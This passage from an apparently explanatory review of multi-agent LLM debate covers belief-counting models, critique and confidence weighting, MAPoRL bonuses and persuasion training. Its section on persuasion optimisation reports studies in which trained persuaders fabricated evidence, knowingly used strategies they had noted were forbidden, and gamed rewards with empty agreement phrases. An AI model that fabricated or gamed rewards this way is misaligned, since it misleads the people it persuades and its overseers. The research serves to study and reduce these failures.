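|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 15.4% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 34.6% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 13.0% | 0.78 |

The condition p̄ = p holds when identical agents all see one another's answers, because they add the same counts and remain identical. It also holds for an agent that sees only its own earlier answers, so the model predicts no average gain when an agent revises alone. When agents see different subsets of the answers, the condition can fail, and each agent then moves towards its neighbours' average, whether or not that brings it closer to the truth. With neighbours averaging 0.4, the agent above would fall to (3 + 1.6) / 9 = 0.51. For agents that differ in belief but have equal total counts and see all the answers, Choi and colleagues show that the belief computed from everyone's pooled counts is again a martingale,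 so the stronger agents lose what the weaker ones gain.

The accuracy of a vote can change even when the agents' average belief stays constant. For example, the model predicts that debate slightly harms the vote of five identical agents with counts (3, 2) that see all five answers. Before the debate, the vote is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, it is right only 66.7% of the time, although each agent is still right 60% of the time on average. All five agents have added the same counts, so they have moved in the same direction and are more likely to be wrong together.

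The theorem assumes that agents ignore each other's arguments when they update. In the arithmetic debate described earlier, agent B gave up 236 because it saw in A's working that 15 × 21 is 315. In the counting model, B adds one to the count for 246 only because A said 246, and it would do the same for a wrong answer. *When Debate Helps* (2026) therefore uses the model as a neutral baseline and reports that practical debates can depart from it.

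### How closely real debates follow the model

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the mean accuracy of five agents over five rounds of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy stayed at about 80% on medical questions and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on commonsense ones. It fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The paper describes accuracy as essentially flat across rounds, which is fair for some tasks but not for formal logic.

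The lines may also leave out the largest change. On arithmetic, mean accuracy in round 1 was 54%, although a single agent answering alone scored 81% in the paper's main comparison. If round 1 means the answers after the first exchange, as this gap suggests, accuracy fell by about 27 points in that exchange and stayed flat afterwards. A more direct test reran the next round five times from the same point on formal logic questions, with each agent seeing only some of the others. In six such comparisons, across two models, average accuracy after the reruns was within 2.3 points of the starting accuracy.

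Voting generally did as well as debate or better across several designs. When each agent saw only some of the others' answers, two rounds of debate averaged 73.3% for Qwen and 69.9% for Llama, which was 3.6 and 2.5 points below voting. When a central agent combined the answers, the averages fell to 65.5% and 60.9%. A larger 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.3% on GSM8K with voting and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods were usually within a point of each other.

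Debate did better on medical questions when the agents were told to play different roles, such as doctor or psychologist. Two rounds of debate then scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote. On GSM8K, however, a similar team with assigned roles scored 80.3% after debate and 93.7% with a vote.

Some of the early evidence for debate may come from how researchers extracted the agents' answers. In tests of the Qwen model on GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% with the extraction method of Du and colleagues. When Choi and colleagues instead told each agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The older method had marked some right answers as wrong because a program could not find them in the text.

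Choi and colleagues also tested how well debate would work if it favoured correct answers. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Five-round debates then averaged 82.9% over the seven benchmarks, about 12 points more than ordinary debates and 6 more than the vote. This version needs the answer key, so nobody can use it on new questions. Two practical versions used the previous round's majority answer instead of the key. In one, agents kept an answer if it matched the majority, and in the other, they copied the majority answer with 30% probability. These averaged 75.2% and 75.8%, much better than ordinary debate but slightly below the vote.

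### Adding critique to the model

Correctness training uses the answer key only during training, in the hope that the agent will still favour right answers without it. Liu, Chen and colleagues extend the counting model to show the effect this would have. After reading the debate, an agent in their version adds to its counts both its neighbours' answers and the result of its own *private critique*, its assessment of which answer the arguments support.

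Suppose the critique always adds m units in total, of which b go to the right answer on average. Let w be the weight that the agent gives to each neighbour's answer. Then

expected new belief = (pS + b + w n p̄) / (S + m + w n)

If the neighbours' average belief again equals the agent's own, subtracting p from both sides leaves

expected change in belief = (b − m p) / (S + m + w n)

The numerator, δ, is the *critique advantage*. It compares the critique's support for the right answer with the support it would give by merely repeating the agent's current belief. When δ is zero, belief is a martingale, as before.

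In the running example, let the critique add one unit, with 0.8 on the right answer and 0.2 on the wrong one. The expected belief becomes

(3 + 0.8 + 2.4) / (5 + 1 + 4) = 6.2 / 10 = 0.62

The advantage is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and dividing it by the new total of 10 gives the rise of 0.02. A critique that put only 0.4 on the right answer, perhaps because a wrong peer wrote more persuasively, would lower the expected belief to 0.58. Even a critique that is right more often than not can lower the agent's expected belief in the right answer if that belief was already higher than the critique's chance of being right.

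This small gain can be enough to make debate useful. In the voting example, the five agents' vote is right 68.3% of the time before debate. One round of debate without critique lowers this to 66.7%, while a round in which each agent adds the same critique raises it to 69.8%.

Each round raises the agent's expected belief by less than the one before, because it adds the same amount of new evidence to a growing total. If δ stays at 0.2, the expected belief rises by 0.020 in the first round, 0.013 in the second and 0.010 in the third, and reaches 0.658 after five. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A constant δ is an optimistic assumption, because it requires the critique to become more accurate as belief rises. If the critique keeps putting 0.8 on the right answer, the expected belief is 0.652 after five rounds and can never rise above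 0.8.

Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar transcripts and their answers become more correlated. Liu and colleagues express the effect on the vote as an effective number of agents,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two agents' answers. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones. The accompanying bound on the vote's error rate is too loose to use with small groups. With two possible answers and beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, it limits the error probability of five independent agents to 10, and no probability can exceed 1.

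Liu and colleagues combine these effects to explain why accuracy on three of their four mathematics benchmarks rose in the early rounds of debate and later declined. The explanation is plausible, but the slowdown depends on agents accumulating counts from every round. A real agent often sees only the latest answers, so it need not become less responsive as the debate continues.

The theory assumes, rather than proves, that training makes critique favour the truth. Even the proposition titled "Training increases critique advantage" has as its premise that debate training makes δ positive, and its conclusion is that belief rises. An untrained agent's δ could be positive, zero or negative, and only experiments can show what training does to it.

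### Self-debate training

Liu and colleagues train one model on its own conflicting answers, a method they call Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL). They use DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as the optimiser. Each training step works as follows.

1. The model answers each question eight times without seeing any other answer, and each response receives a correctness reward and an advantage.
2. For a random sample of the questions that received both right and wrong answers, the method selects two of the eight responses. *Random pairing* picks any two. *Frequency-based pairing* takes one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
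3. The method writes a new prompt containing the question and both responses. One response appears as the model's own earlier answer and the other as a different agent's. The prompt tells the model to find where they conflict, explain any errors, and then either switch or defend its earlier answer.
4. The model writes four or eight second-round responses to this prompt, depending on its size. Each earns +1 or −1 for its own final answer, and its advantage comes from comparison with the other responses to the same prompt.
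5. One update trains the model on both the first-round and the second-round responses.

Suppose the eight first answers to the arithmetic question are 246 four times, 236 three times and 15,228 once. Frequency-based pairing puts a solution that ends in 246 beside one that ends in 236. If six of the eight second-round responses choose 246 and two choose 236, each correct response has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The training therefore penalises choosing the result of the faulty multiplication when it appears beside a correct solution, as it would in a debate. Unlike the correction bonus, it gives no extra reward for changing an answer, and a first answer gets no credit for helping in the second round.

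In this example, random pairing would give two responses with the same answer about 32% of the time. Liu and colleagues argue that these pairs can teach the model to confirm an answer instead of always revising it.

About 14% of random pairs would pair 246 with the stray 15,228, an easier contrast than 246 and 236. About 11% would contain two different wrong answers, and the model would earn a positive reward on those only by rejecting both. Frequency-based pairing guarantees a disagreement, but both answers can still be wrong. The most common answer is usually more likely to be right, so the method randomizes the order of the two responses. Otherwise the model could learn to pick whichever came first.

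The experiments trained small Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Most of the debate training happened early in each run, because later the second-round responses to a prompt were increasingly often all correct, which left no differences to learn from. Training used only two responses at a time, whereas the main tests used five agents and a different prompt. The trained models still scored higher after debate than models trained with DAPO alone.

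### Measuring the critique

A model that solves more problems alone will also do better in a debate, so higher accuracy doesn't show that critique improved. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that δ is hard to measure directly and offer two substitute measures. For both, they compare the 4-billion-parameter model trained by SDRL, using frequency-based pairing, with the same model trained by DAPO alone.

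One substitute measure used a language model to grade written critiques on a nine-point scale. The average total rose from 3.17 to 3.74, mostly because the critiques were more specific and engaged better with the other agents. The score for mathematical and logical correctness, which is closest to what the theory requires, rose only from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3. On the 2024 AIME problems, it hardly changed, from 0.46 to 0.47.

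The other substitute counts how often agents changed their answers after one round of debate:

| Training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO alone | 3.3% | 5.3% | 2.0 points |
| SDRL | 2.2% | 9.4% | 7.2 points |

This is the better evidence, because identical agents that only counted answers would have an expected net gain of zero. SDRL increased useful revisions on all four benchmarks and reduced harmful ones on three. On MATH 500, the net effect changed from a 1.6-point loss to a 1.2-point gain. The model trained by DAPO alone also had a positive average net effect, so some ability to judge a peer's work carries over from solving problems alone.

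The appendix also calls the net gain δ, but this is not the δ in the theory. The theory's δ is the advantage before it is divided by the total count, while the net gain corresponds to the change in belief after that division. In the running example, an advantage of 0.2 changed belief by only 0.02. The measured gain of 7.2 points can't be converted into a value for the theory's δ, because nobody knows what counts would describe a real model. The gain does show that revision favoured right answers in these debates, which is what the assumption means in practice.

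Agents trained with SDRL can still adopt a wrong answer during debate. Liu and colleagues describe a MATH 500 problem in which the agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which equals 2k + 2. One agent went further than the problem required and gave the coefficient of k, 2, as its answer. As the debate continued, more agents adopted this answer, with longer explanations. Wrong responses in this example were on average about three times as long as right ones at the start, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the long explanations dominated the shared transcript. A model of debate that counts each answer once cannot represent this effect of length.

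### Confidence, diverse starts and a rival theory

Weighting answers by confidence, like critique, can make right answers count for more. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent report its confidence from 0 to 10 and use that number as a weight. In their version of the counting model, an agent adds a neighbour's confidence, scaled to between 0 and 1, instead of adding one.

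In this example, the same agent has counts (3, 2) and four neighbours with beliefs of 0.6. If right answers come with a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones with 0.5, the agent's expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to about 0.64 in one round, even if no agent evaluates an argument. But if wrong answers come with more confidence than right ones, the same rule lowers that belief.

Zhu and colleagues state a theorem that expected belief never falls, and sometimes rises, if right answers have higher average confidence than wrong ones. The condition needs to be slightly stronger. Suppose half of right answers have confidence 1 and the other half have 0.02, while wrong answers always have 0.5. Right answers then average 0.51, but belief still falls on average, because very confident answers also increase the total that the agent divides by. A clear and consistent difference in confidence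 avoids the problem.

Zhu and colleagues train their models, although confidence weighting could in principle work without training. Before training, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 64% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Qwen2.5-7B, where 50% would be chance. Training raised both figures to about 75%. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded agents in debate for right answers and for confidence that matched their accuracy. During this stage, the agents began to write only a final answer and ignore their peers. Zhu and colleagues therefore rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced", although an agent could also write these without engaging with its peers.

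A second version was trained without the confidence reward to separate the effect of confidence from that of correctness training. Both versions began their debates from deliberately diverse answers. The version with the confidence reward scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons across two models and eight test sets, though by less than a point in six of those. Confidence therefore seems to improve on correctness training alone, but usually only slightly.

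Starting the debate with diverse answers helps even without training. The system samples ten answers and greedily selects five that include as many different final answers as possible. The share of questions for which at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama. Raising the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was not a substitute because it mostly changed the wording of the reasoning, and sometimes its language, while the final answers stayed the same.

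Starting with more diverse answers does not make belief in the right answer drift upward, because the debate itself is unchanged. It can even reduce the initial support for that answer. If seven of ten samples give the right answer, 246, and the other three all differ from each other, the five selected for diversity include 246 only twice, so its share drops from 70% to 40%. Zhu and colleagues prove that diversity helps, but only by assuming that debate succeeds at least as often when it starts with more distinct answers. This assumption is reasonable if agents can recognise a right answer when it appears. Untrained debate from diverse answers beat the vote on most of the individual test sets, but it did worse on MMLU, a broad test covering 57 subjects, scoring 74.3% against 76.4% with Qwen and 68.7% against 71.1% with Llama.

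A rival theory assumes that agents do have this ability. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues in which agents infer a hidden concept behind the question. Each response is evidence for the concepts that would make it more probable. If at least one opening response fits the true concept better than any other concept, debate can amplify that response. Under some further conditions, the final answer is then more likely to be right than a vote on the opening answers.

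Suppose the correct answer is 246, but two agents answer 236 and one answers 246. A majority vote returns 236. Suppose also that each 236 response is twice as probable if 236 is correct as if 246 is, while the working behind 246 is ten times as probable if 246 is correct as if 236 is. An agent that began undecided should combine these into odds of 10 to 4 in favour of 246, a probability of about 71%. If the agent had only counted answers, starting from counts of (1, 1), its belief in 246 would be 2/5, or 40%.

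Yoa and colleagues point out that the two theorems are compatible because they describe different agents. Hu and colleagues assume that a sound argument carries more weight than a faulty one, while Choi and colleagues assume that both carry equal weight. The rival theory also assumes that the responses are independent given the concept. But copies of one model often make the same mistake, and an agent that treats their responses as independent evidence will become too confident in that mistake.

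Yoa and colleagues use the comparison to decide when to debate. In their system, a leading agent answers alone and saves computation by consulting a peer only if the probabilities of its answer tokens indicate uncertainty. They prove that this improves accuracy on average, assuming that a consulted peer is sometimes right and that seeing a right response makes the leader more likely to be right. The leader must therefore still be able to tell good responses from bad ones. The second assumption plays the same role as a positive δ in the theory of Liu and colleagues.

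## Bonuses for correcting oneself and for persuading others

A correctness reward depends only on an agent's latest answer, so an agent that kept 246 throughout the arithmetic debate earns the same reward as one that began with 236 and corrected it. Developers who want better revisions can also reward the change itself. In MAPoRL, Park and colleagues add four such bonuses to the verifier's score. Two correction bonuses depend on how an agent revises its own answer, and two persuasion bonuses depend on how the majority answer changes after the agent has answered.

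### MAPoRL's four bonuses

An agent receives a correction bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one, and an equal penalty for the reverse. The size is α₁ if most of the other agents were right before the change and α₀ if most of them were wrong. The purpose of α₁ is to teach agents to accept correct information, while α₀ is meant to teach them to get something useful out of wrong answers.

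Persuasion bonuses instead depend on how the majority answer changes. If the majority goes from wrong to right between one turn and the next, every agent receives a bonus for its earlier answer, and if the majority goes from right to wrong, every agent receives a penalty. The bonus or penalty has size β₁ for an agent whose earlier answer was right and β₀ for an agent whose earlier answer was wrong. So β₁ rewards persuading others of a right answer, while β₀ rewards wrong answers that still help others, as 236 might because the working behind it is mostly sound.

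Let c be 1 when the agent's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let m be the same for the majority. Then

correction bonus = α × (c after − c before)

persuasion bonus = β × (m after − m before)

where α is α₁ or α₀ and β is β₁ or β₀, as above. The correction bonus goes to the revised answer and the persuasion bonus to the answer that came before the majority moved.

Suppose agent A begins with 246 while B and C both begin with 236. B reads A's working, finds the faulty product and switches to 246. A and C keep their answers. The majority has gone from wrong to right, and the bonuses are:

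| Agent | First answer | Second answer | Correction bonus | Persuasion bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 246 | 246 | none | +β₁ |
| B | 236 | 246 | +α₀ | +β₀ |
| C | 236 | 236 | none | +β₀ |

(The majority here counts all three agents. Park and colleagues define the correction bonus by the majority of the *others*, and B's two peers disagree with each other, which their rules don't cover.)

A and B earn their bonuses for the intended reasons. C earns β₀ although it contributed nothing and is still wrong, because the rule depends only on what happened after C's answer, not on whether the answer caused it. Penalties have the same problem. If A and B both begin with 246 and A then switches to C's 236, the majority goes from right to wrong, and B loses β₁ for A's mistake.

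If α₀ = α₁, the correction bonus does not depend on the majority. If β₀ = β₁, every agent receives the same persuasion bonus whatever it answered, so the bonus is a team reward for improving the majority answer. Park and colleagues ran their three-turn debates with all four bonuses set to the same value (0, 1 or 2). Those runs therefore tested an extra reward for improvement, but not whether it helps to treat right and wrong majorities differently. The bonuses improved results, but Park and colleagues call the gain relatively modest.

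Equal correction bonuses prevent an agent from gaining reward by changing its mind back and forth, because it earns α for going from wrong to right and loses α for going back to wrong. With α₁ = 2 and α₀ = 0, an agent could earn 2 by joining a right majority and later abandon the right answer without a penalty when the majority was wrong. An agent that always copies the majority would never receive a correction penalty under those settings, so only the verifier's score would discourage it from copying mistakes.

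### What the transition counts show

To separate the effects, Park and colleagues trained agents for two-turn debates, setting one bonus at a time to 2. They counted how often answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and took the difference. For the correction bonuses, they counted changes in the agent's own answer, separately for cases where the majority was right and where it was wrong. For the persuasion bonuses, they counted changes in the majority's answer, separately for agents whose own answer had been right and those whose answer had been wrong.

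The percentages in the preprint don't match its counts. In both tables, the headings of the two difference columns are swapped. The preprint also lists one difference as 0.0661, but the counts give 0.1244 − 0.0563 = 0.0681. It lists one count as 0.0686, but the difference beside it is correct only if the count is 0.0069. The table below corrects these errors. Its middle columns give helpful changes minus harmful ones, as a percentage of all cases.

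| Bonus set to 2 | Without bonus | With bonus | Effect stated | Effect recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α₁: revising when the majority is right | 17.57 | 19.24 | 9.5% gain | 9.5% gain |
| α₀: revising when the majority is wrong | 6.81 | 6.78 | 2.57% gain | 0.4% loss |
| β₁: influence of a right answer | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.32% loss | 6.6% gain |
| β₀: influence of a wrong answer | −2.27 | −1.99 | 17.2% gain | 12.3% smaller net loss |

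Park and colleagues conclude that rewarding agents for persuading others while correct did not help, but the corrected figures show a small gain. They also conclude that rewarding agents for leaving a wrong majority helped a little, but the corrected figures show no gain. These numbers are from the preprint, and the version published at the 2025 ACL conference may differ.

All the percentages are relative, which makes small effects look large. The 6.6% gain for β₁ is a tenth of a percentage point. Park and colleagues report one figure for each setting, without repeated runs or error margins. If each share came from their 1,319 held-out GSM8K questions, a share of 5% would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Three of the four effects are smaller than that, and two training runs with identical settings could easily differ by more.

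The effect of α₁, the bonus for persuadability, is large enough to take more seriously, and it seems to have come mainly from agents becoming more stable. They abandoned right answers about half as often when the majority agreed with them, with the share of such changes falling from 5.29% to 2.70%. They did not accept more corrections, since changes from wrong to right when the majority was right fell slightly, from 22.86% to 21.94% of cases.

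The result for β₀ was similar. It was meant to make wrong answers more useful to others, so the majority should have changed from wrong to right more often after an agent's wrong answer. Instead, this happened less often, in 1.61% of cases rather than 2.26%. The net figure improved because the majority also changed from right to wrong less often. All four kinds of change in the majority became rarer, and their combined share fell from 9.70% to 7.20%.

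α₁ is plausibly easier to learn from than α₀ because an agent can earn α₁ by copying the majority and avoid the penalty by staying with it. To earn α₀, the agent must find the right answer when most of its peers have missed it, which takes some mathematical ability that a bonus can't supply.

The two rows without bonuses are also hard to reconcile. In one table, agents' own answers changed from wrong to right in 35% of cases and from right to wrong in 11%, a large net improvement. In the other, the majority answer got slightly worse. Both could be true if most corrections happened in groups where the majority did not change, but it seems more likely that the tables count cases differently. This is another reason to treat the experiment as a first look at the bonuses, not a measurement of their effects.

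### Persuasion rewards that ignore the truth

MAPoRL's persuasion bonuses are positive only when the majority becomes right. Several groups have trained persuaders with rewards that lack this condition. These persuaders mostly argue with a listener instead of taking part in a debate, but the experiments show what a persuasion bonus could teach if it were given regardless of correctness.

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained 3-billion-parameter models to argue for a given claim in conversation with a fixed listener, Qwen2.5-7B. After each reply, the listener rates its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, both from 0 to 4. The agreement score is

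S = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

and always lies between 0 and 1. The reward for a turn is the change in S, divided by the largest change that was possible in that direction. If S rises from 0.25 to 0.50, the reward is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. If it rises from 0.75 to 1, the reward is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, because winning over somebody who already mostly agrees counts as harder. A fall from 0.50 to 0.25 gives −0.5. Further terms control format and text quality, and PPO does the training, one turn at a time.

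The formula does not take into account whether the claim is true. This is understandable, because the topics in *ToMAP* are controversial questions that often have no answer key. But if the arithmetic debate used the same reward, an agent assigned to defend 236 would receive as much for moving a listener from 246 toward 236 as its opponent would for moving the listener from 236 toward 246.

The system's name stands for Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader. Before each turn, it lists likely objections to the claim, and a small separate classifier estimates how far the listener agrees with each. In conversations where each side spoke three times, the full system moved agreement by an average of 17.5 points when built on a Qwen model and 24.4 when built on a Llama model. Reinforcement learning without the objection list and classifier moved it by 14.6 and 21.8 points. The untrained models moved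 it by 11.8 and 12.4, and GPT-4o, a much larger model, by 12.5.

Some of what the persuaders learned was specific to the listener they trained with. Plain reinforcement learning raised the Qwen persuader's average effect on that listener from 8.4 to 14.7 points, but lowered its effect on Phi-4, which it had not trained with, from 21.5 to 16.2. With the full system, its effect on Phi-4 was 22.0, about the same as before training. The Llama persuader improved against Phi-4, so training does not always weaken a persuader's effect on an unfamiliar listener.

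*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea but gives rewards more often. After every turn, the method asks the listener model three yes-or-no questions in a temporary copy of the conversation, such as whether the listener feels more open to the proposal. It reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model, and the persuader earns half the change in the average score. A larger final reward ranges from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, adjusted by a model that judges the persuader's strategy.

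In 120 test scenarios, on matters such as healthcare and financial advice, the trained 4-billion-parameter persuader won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the per-turn reward and 25.8% for the best untrained model. Every system was rejected about 4% to 11% of the time, so the gain came mostly from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. Like MAPoRL's bonuses, the per-turn reward is based on the change from before to after, but it tracks how receptive the listener is rather than whether the majority is right.

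Listeners often give up right answers under this kind of pressure. *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) found this with trained persuaders. Unoptimised persuasion can have the same effect. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o initially got 55.9% of answers right on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After three turns of misleading arguments, it got 27.3% right. That figure is a share of all questions, although the paper describes it as the share of cases in which GPT-4o retained its correct stance. GPT-4o kept about 49% of the answers it had initially got right.

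### Fabrication and how to reduce it

A reward based only on a listener's belief is the same whether the persuader changed that belief with sound arguments or invented facts. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) measured how such a reward affects honesty, using historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabrication fairly easy to detect because claims about the evidence can be checked against the list.

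Wei and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as persuaders. The persuader plays the prosecutor, and a larger model plays a juror who reports a probability of conviction after each of three turns. The reward is the juror's final probability minus the initial one, plus a small amount for correct format. It does not depend on whether the accused was guilty. They trained the models on 1,121 cases for 100 steps of GRPO and tested them on another 100 cases. One type of juror started with a probability of 0.5 and a more stubborn type with 0.1.

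With the stubborn juror, the average rise in the probability of conviction went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger, out of a possible 0.9. Fabricated claims increased from about one per game to more than six. By the end, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% of games for a model trained against the neutral one. Nobody had instructed the models to lie. The fabrication also carried over to two settings they had not trained in, one about selling a house and one about nutrition advice.

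Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 conversations to see which behaviours went with larger changes in the juror's belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror and false information had some of the strongest associations, but so did ordinary logical argument. Honest persuasion could therefore also earn a high reward. Training seems to have reinforced whichever successful behaviour was easiest to find, which for small models may well be making things up.

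Some of the fabrication was probably unintentional. The researchers collected false claims from models at different stages of training and asked those models whether each claim was true. Models from later stages were worse at recognising the same false claims, and all the models did worse when asked in the middle of the prosecution than when asked separately. In debate, the same agent has to persuade others and check their claims, so training it only to persuade may make it worse at checking.

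The remedies differed considerably in how well they worked:

- **Instructions.** A prompt that defined acceptable and unacceptable strategies reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. The effect faded once reinforcement learning began. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden and then used it.
- **Honest examples.** Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 614 conversations without unacceptable strategies before reinforcement learning. With examples from GPT-5.4-mini, the initial reductions were 45% and 16%, but they also shrank during training.
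- **Penalties.** Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each unacceptable strategy that a judge model found reduced their number by 57% and 55% after 200 steps. With the GPT-5.4-mini examples as well, the reductions were 72% and 61%.
- **Training to detect fabrication.** An extra training objective made the models almost perfect at identifying fabricated claims. They used about as many unacceptable strategies as before.

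The penalty was the only remedy that lasted, and it made the models less persuasive. The effect on the juror grew by 27% and 26% during penalised training without the examples, and by 31% and 49% with them. Without a penalty it had grown by 76% and 132%, though from a somewhat different prompt. The penalty also reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced falsehood, the more serious problem in a debate about facts. Because the same judge model applied the penalty and counted the violations, some of the improvement may come from violations that the judge no longer detects.

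The failure of detection training matters for debaters with correctness rewards because a model can know that a claim is false and still gain by making it. MAPoRL's persuasion bonus removes much of that incentive because it becomes a penalty when the majority moves to a wrong answer. But the bonus doesn't depend on whether the argument is sound. An agent earns the same β₁ whether it persuades its peers that the answer is 246 by inventing a rule of arithmetic or by pointing out the faulty product. As a similar safeguard, some judged-debate systems reward critics for convincing a judge of the truth.

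### Learning both to accept and to resist

The listener can also be trained, and the obvious way to protect it from misleading arguments is to reward it for keeping its answer. Whether this helps depends on how often its first answer is right. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, separate two abilities. *Resistance*, R, is the share of initially right answers that an agent keeps after it sees its peers' answers. *Utility*, U, is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. If the agent is right with probability p at first, its accuracy afterwards is

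p × R + (1 − p) × U

For example, an agent might be right 60% of the time and have an equally accurate peer whose errors are independent. If the agent never changes its answer, R is 1 and U is 0, and its accuracy stays at 60%. If it always copies the peer, R and U are both 0.6, and its accuracy is still 60%. If it keeps 90% of its right answers (R = 0.9) and corrects 40% of its wrong ones (U = 0.4), its accuracy rises to 0.54 + 0.16 = 70%.

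Training on only one kind of case tends to produce one of these extremes. Never changing its answer is a perfect strategy for the model if the peer is wrong in every training example, and so is always agreeing if the peer is always right. The model can learn either strategy without reading the peer's argument. When both kinds of case are equally common, each strategy fails half the time, and the model has to use the content of the argument to do better.

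This is the reasoning behind Persuasion-Balanced Training. The method has models discuss questions with known answers in branching dialogues and turns the branches into preference pairs, much as DPSDP does. The preferred response either gives up a wrong answer after a good correction or keeps a right answer despite a bad correction. The trained models became harder to mislead and still accepted valid corrections. When a stronger and a weaker model debated without this training, the team's accuracy depended heavily on which of them answered first. With the training, the stronger model more consistently raised the weaker one to its level.

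*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* supports the same conclusion with a similar method, Holistic DPO, which mixes helpful and misleading persuasion in its training pairs. On safety questions, Holistic DPO raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%. Unlike training that only taught resistance, it also made the model more receptive to corrections. The GPT-4o results show why both measurements are necessary. The model accepted 85% of the helpful corrections to its wrong answers, but it also gave up 51% of its right answers.

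Song and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning in a quiz where the model sees its peers' answers before giving its own. The supervised model learned from standard responses containing the right answer. It corrected more mistakes, raising utility by 6.6 points, but its resistance fell by 16.3 points. An agent that starts at 60% accuracy would lose about 7 points overall. GRPO with a correctness reward kept most of the improvement in utility and left resistance within a point of the untrained model's. No special bonus was needed, perhaps because the training prompts already contained peers who were sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

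Even the best configuration scored lower after seeing the peers (60.7%) than alone (65.6%), but the test makes improvement difficult. Each simulated peer randomly supports the model or opposes it in one of two ways, and the peers are right only a third of the time. Because they are much weaker than the model, it should usually keep its own answer.

The quiz also shows that the model was more likely to adopt answers from peers that had agreed with it in earlier rounds, whether or not it had been right. As past agreement rose from 0% to 100%, the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model went from keeping 67.5% of its right answers to keeping 54.0% when peers proposed a plausible wrong one. When peers had the right answer, the share of its mistakes that it corrected rose slightly, from 67.1% to 72.5%. Past agreement is a poor guide to accuracy among debaters that share the same weaknesses.

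### The four transitions

Between turns, an answer can go from right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right or wrong to wrong. The table shows how each reward or training method treats these transitions on a question with two possible answers. The transitions are in the majority's answer for the persuasion bonus and in the listener's answer for the truth-blind reward, which goes to the persuader.

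| Reward or training | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correction bonus | 0 | −α | +α | 0 |
| Persuasion bonus | 0 | −β | +β | 0 |
| Truth-blind reward, right claim | about 0 | penalty | reward | about 0 |
| Truth-blind reward, wrong claim | about 0 | reward | penalty | about 0 |
| Resistance training only | favoured | discouraged | no examples | no examples |
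| Acceptance training only | no examples | no examples | favoured | discouraged |
| Balanced training | favoured | discouraged | favoured | discouraged |

A bonus of zero can still influence training, because updates depend on the advantage. Suppose an agent has the right answer, the majority is wrong, and the agent switches to the majority's answer in half of its attempts. Its average correction bonus is −α₀ / 2, so keeping the right answer, which earns a bonus of zero, has an advantage of +α₀ / 2. Similarly, keeping a wrong answer has a negative advantage if the agent corrects it in other attempts.

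Park and colleagues also counted the transitions of a small Phi-3 model before and after MAPoRL training. They left the first turn untrained in this experiment, so both versions began with the same accuracy. One task was GSM8K. The other was ANLI, in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another. Converted to resistance and utility, the results for the second turn are:

| Task | Agents | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
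|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Untrained | 86.6% | 31.6% |
| GSM8K | Trained | 96.6% | 44.3% |
| ANLI | Untrained | 85.1% | 14.7% |
| ANLI | Trained | 82.1% | 24.5% |

On GSM8K, the trained agents got better at both correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones, and keeping right ones accounted for more of the gain in accuracy. On ANLI, they corrected more mistakes but gave up slightly more right answers. Agents can check a peer's arithmetic line by line, but there are fewer definite errors to find in an argument about what a sentence implies. That may be why training on ANLI made them more willing to change their answers but no better at judging when not to.

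## Dividing credit among turns and agents

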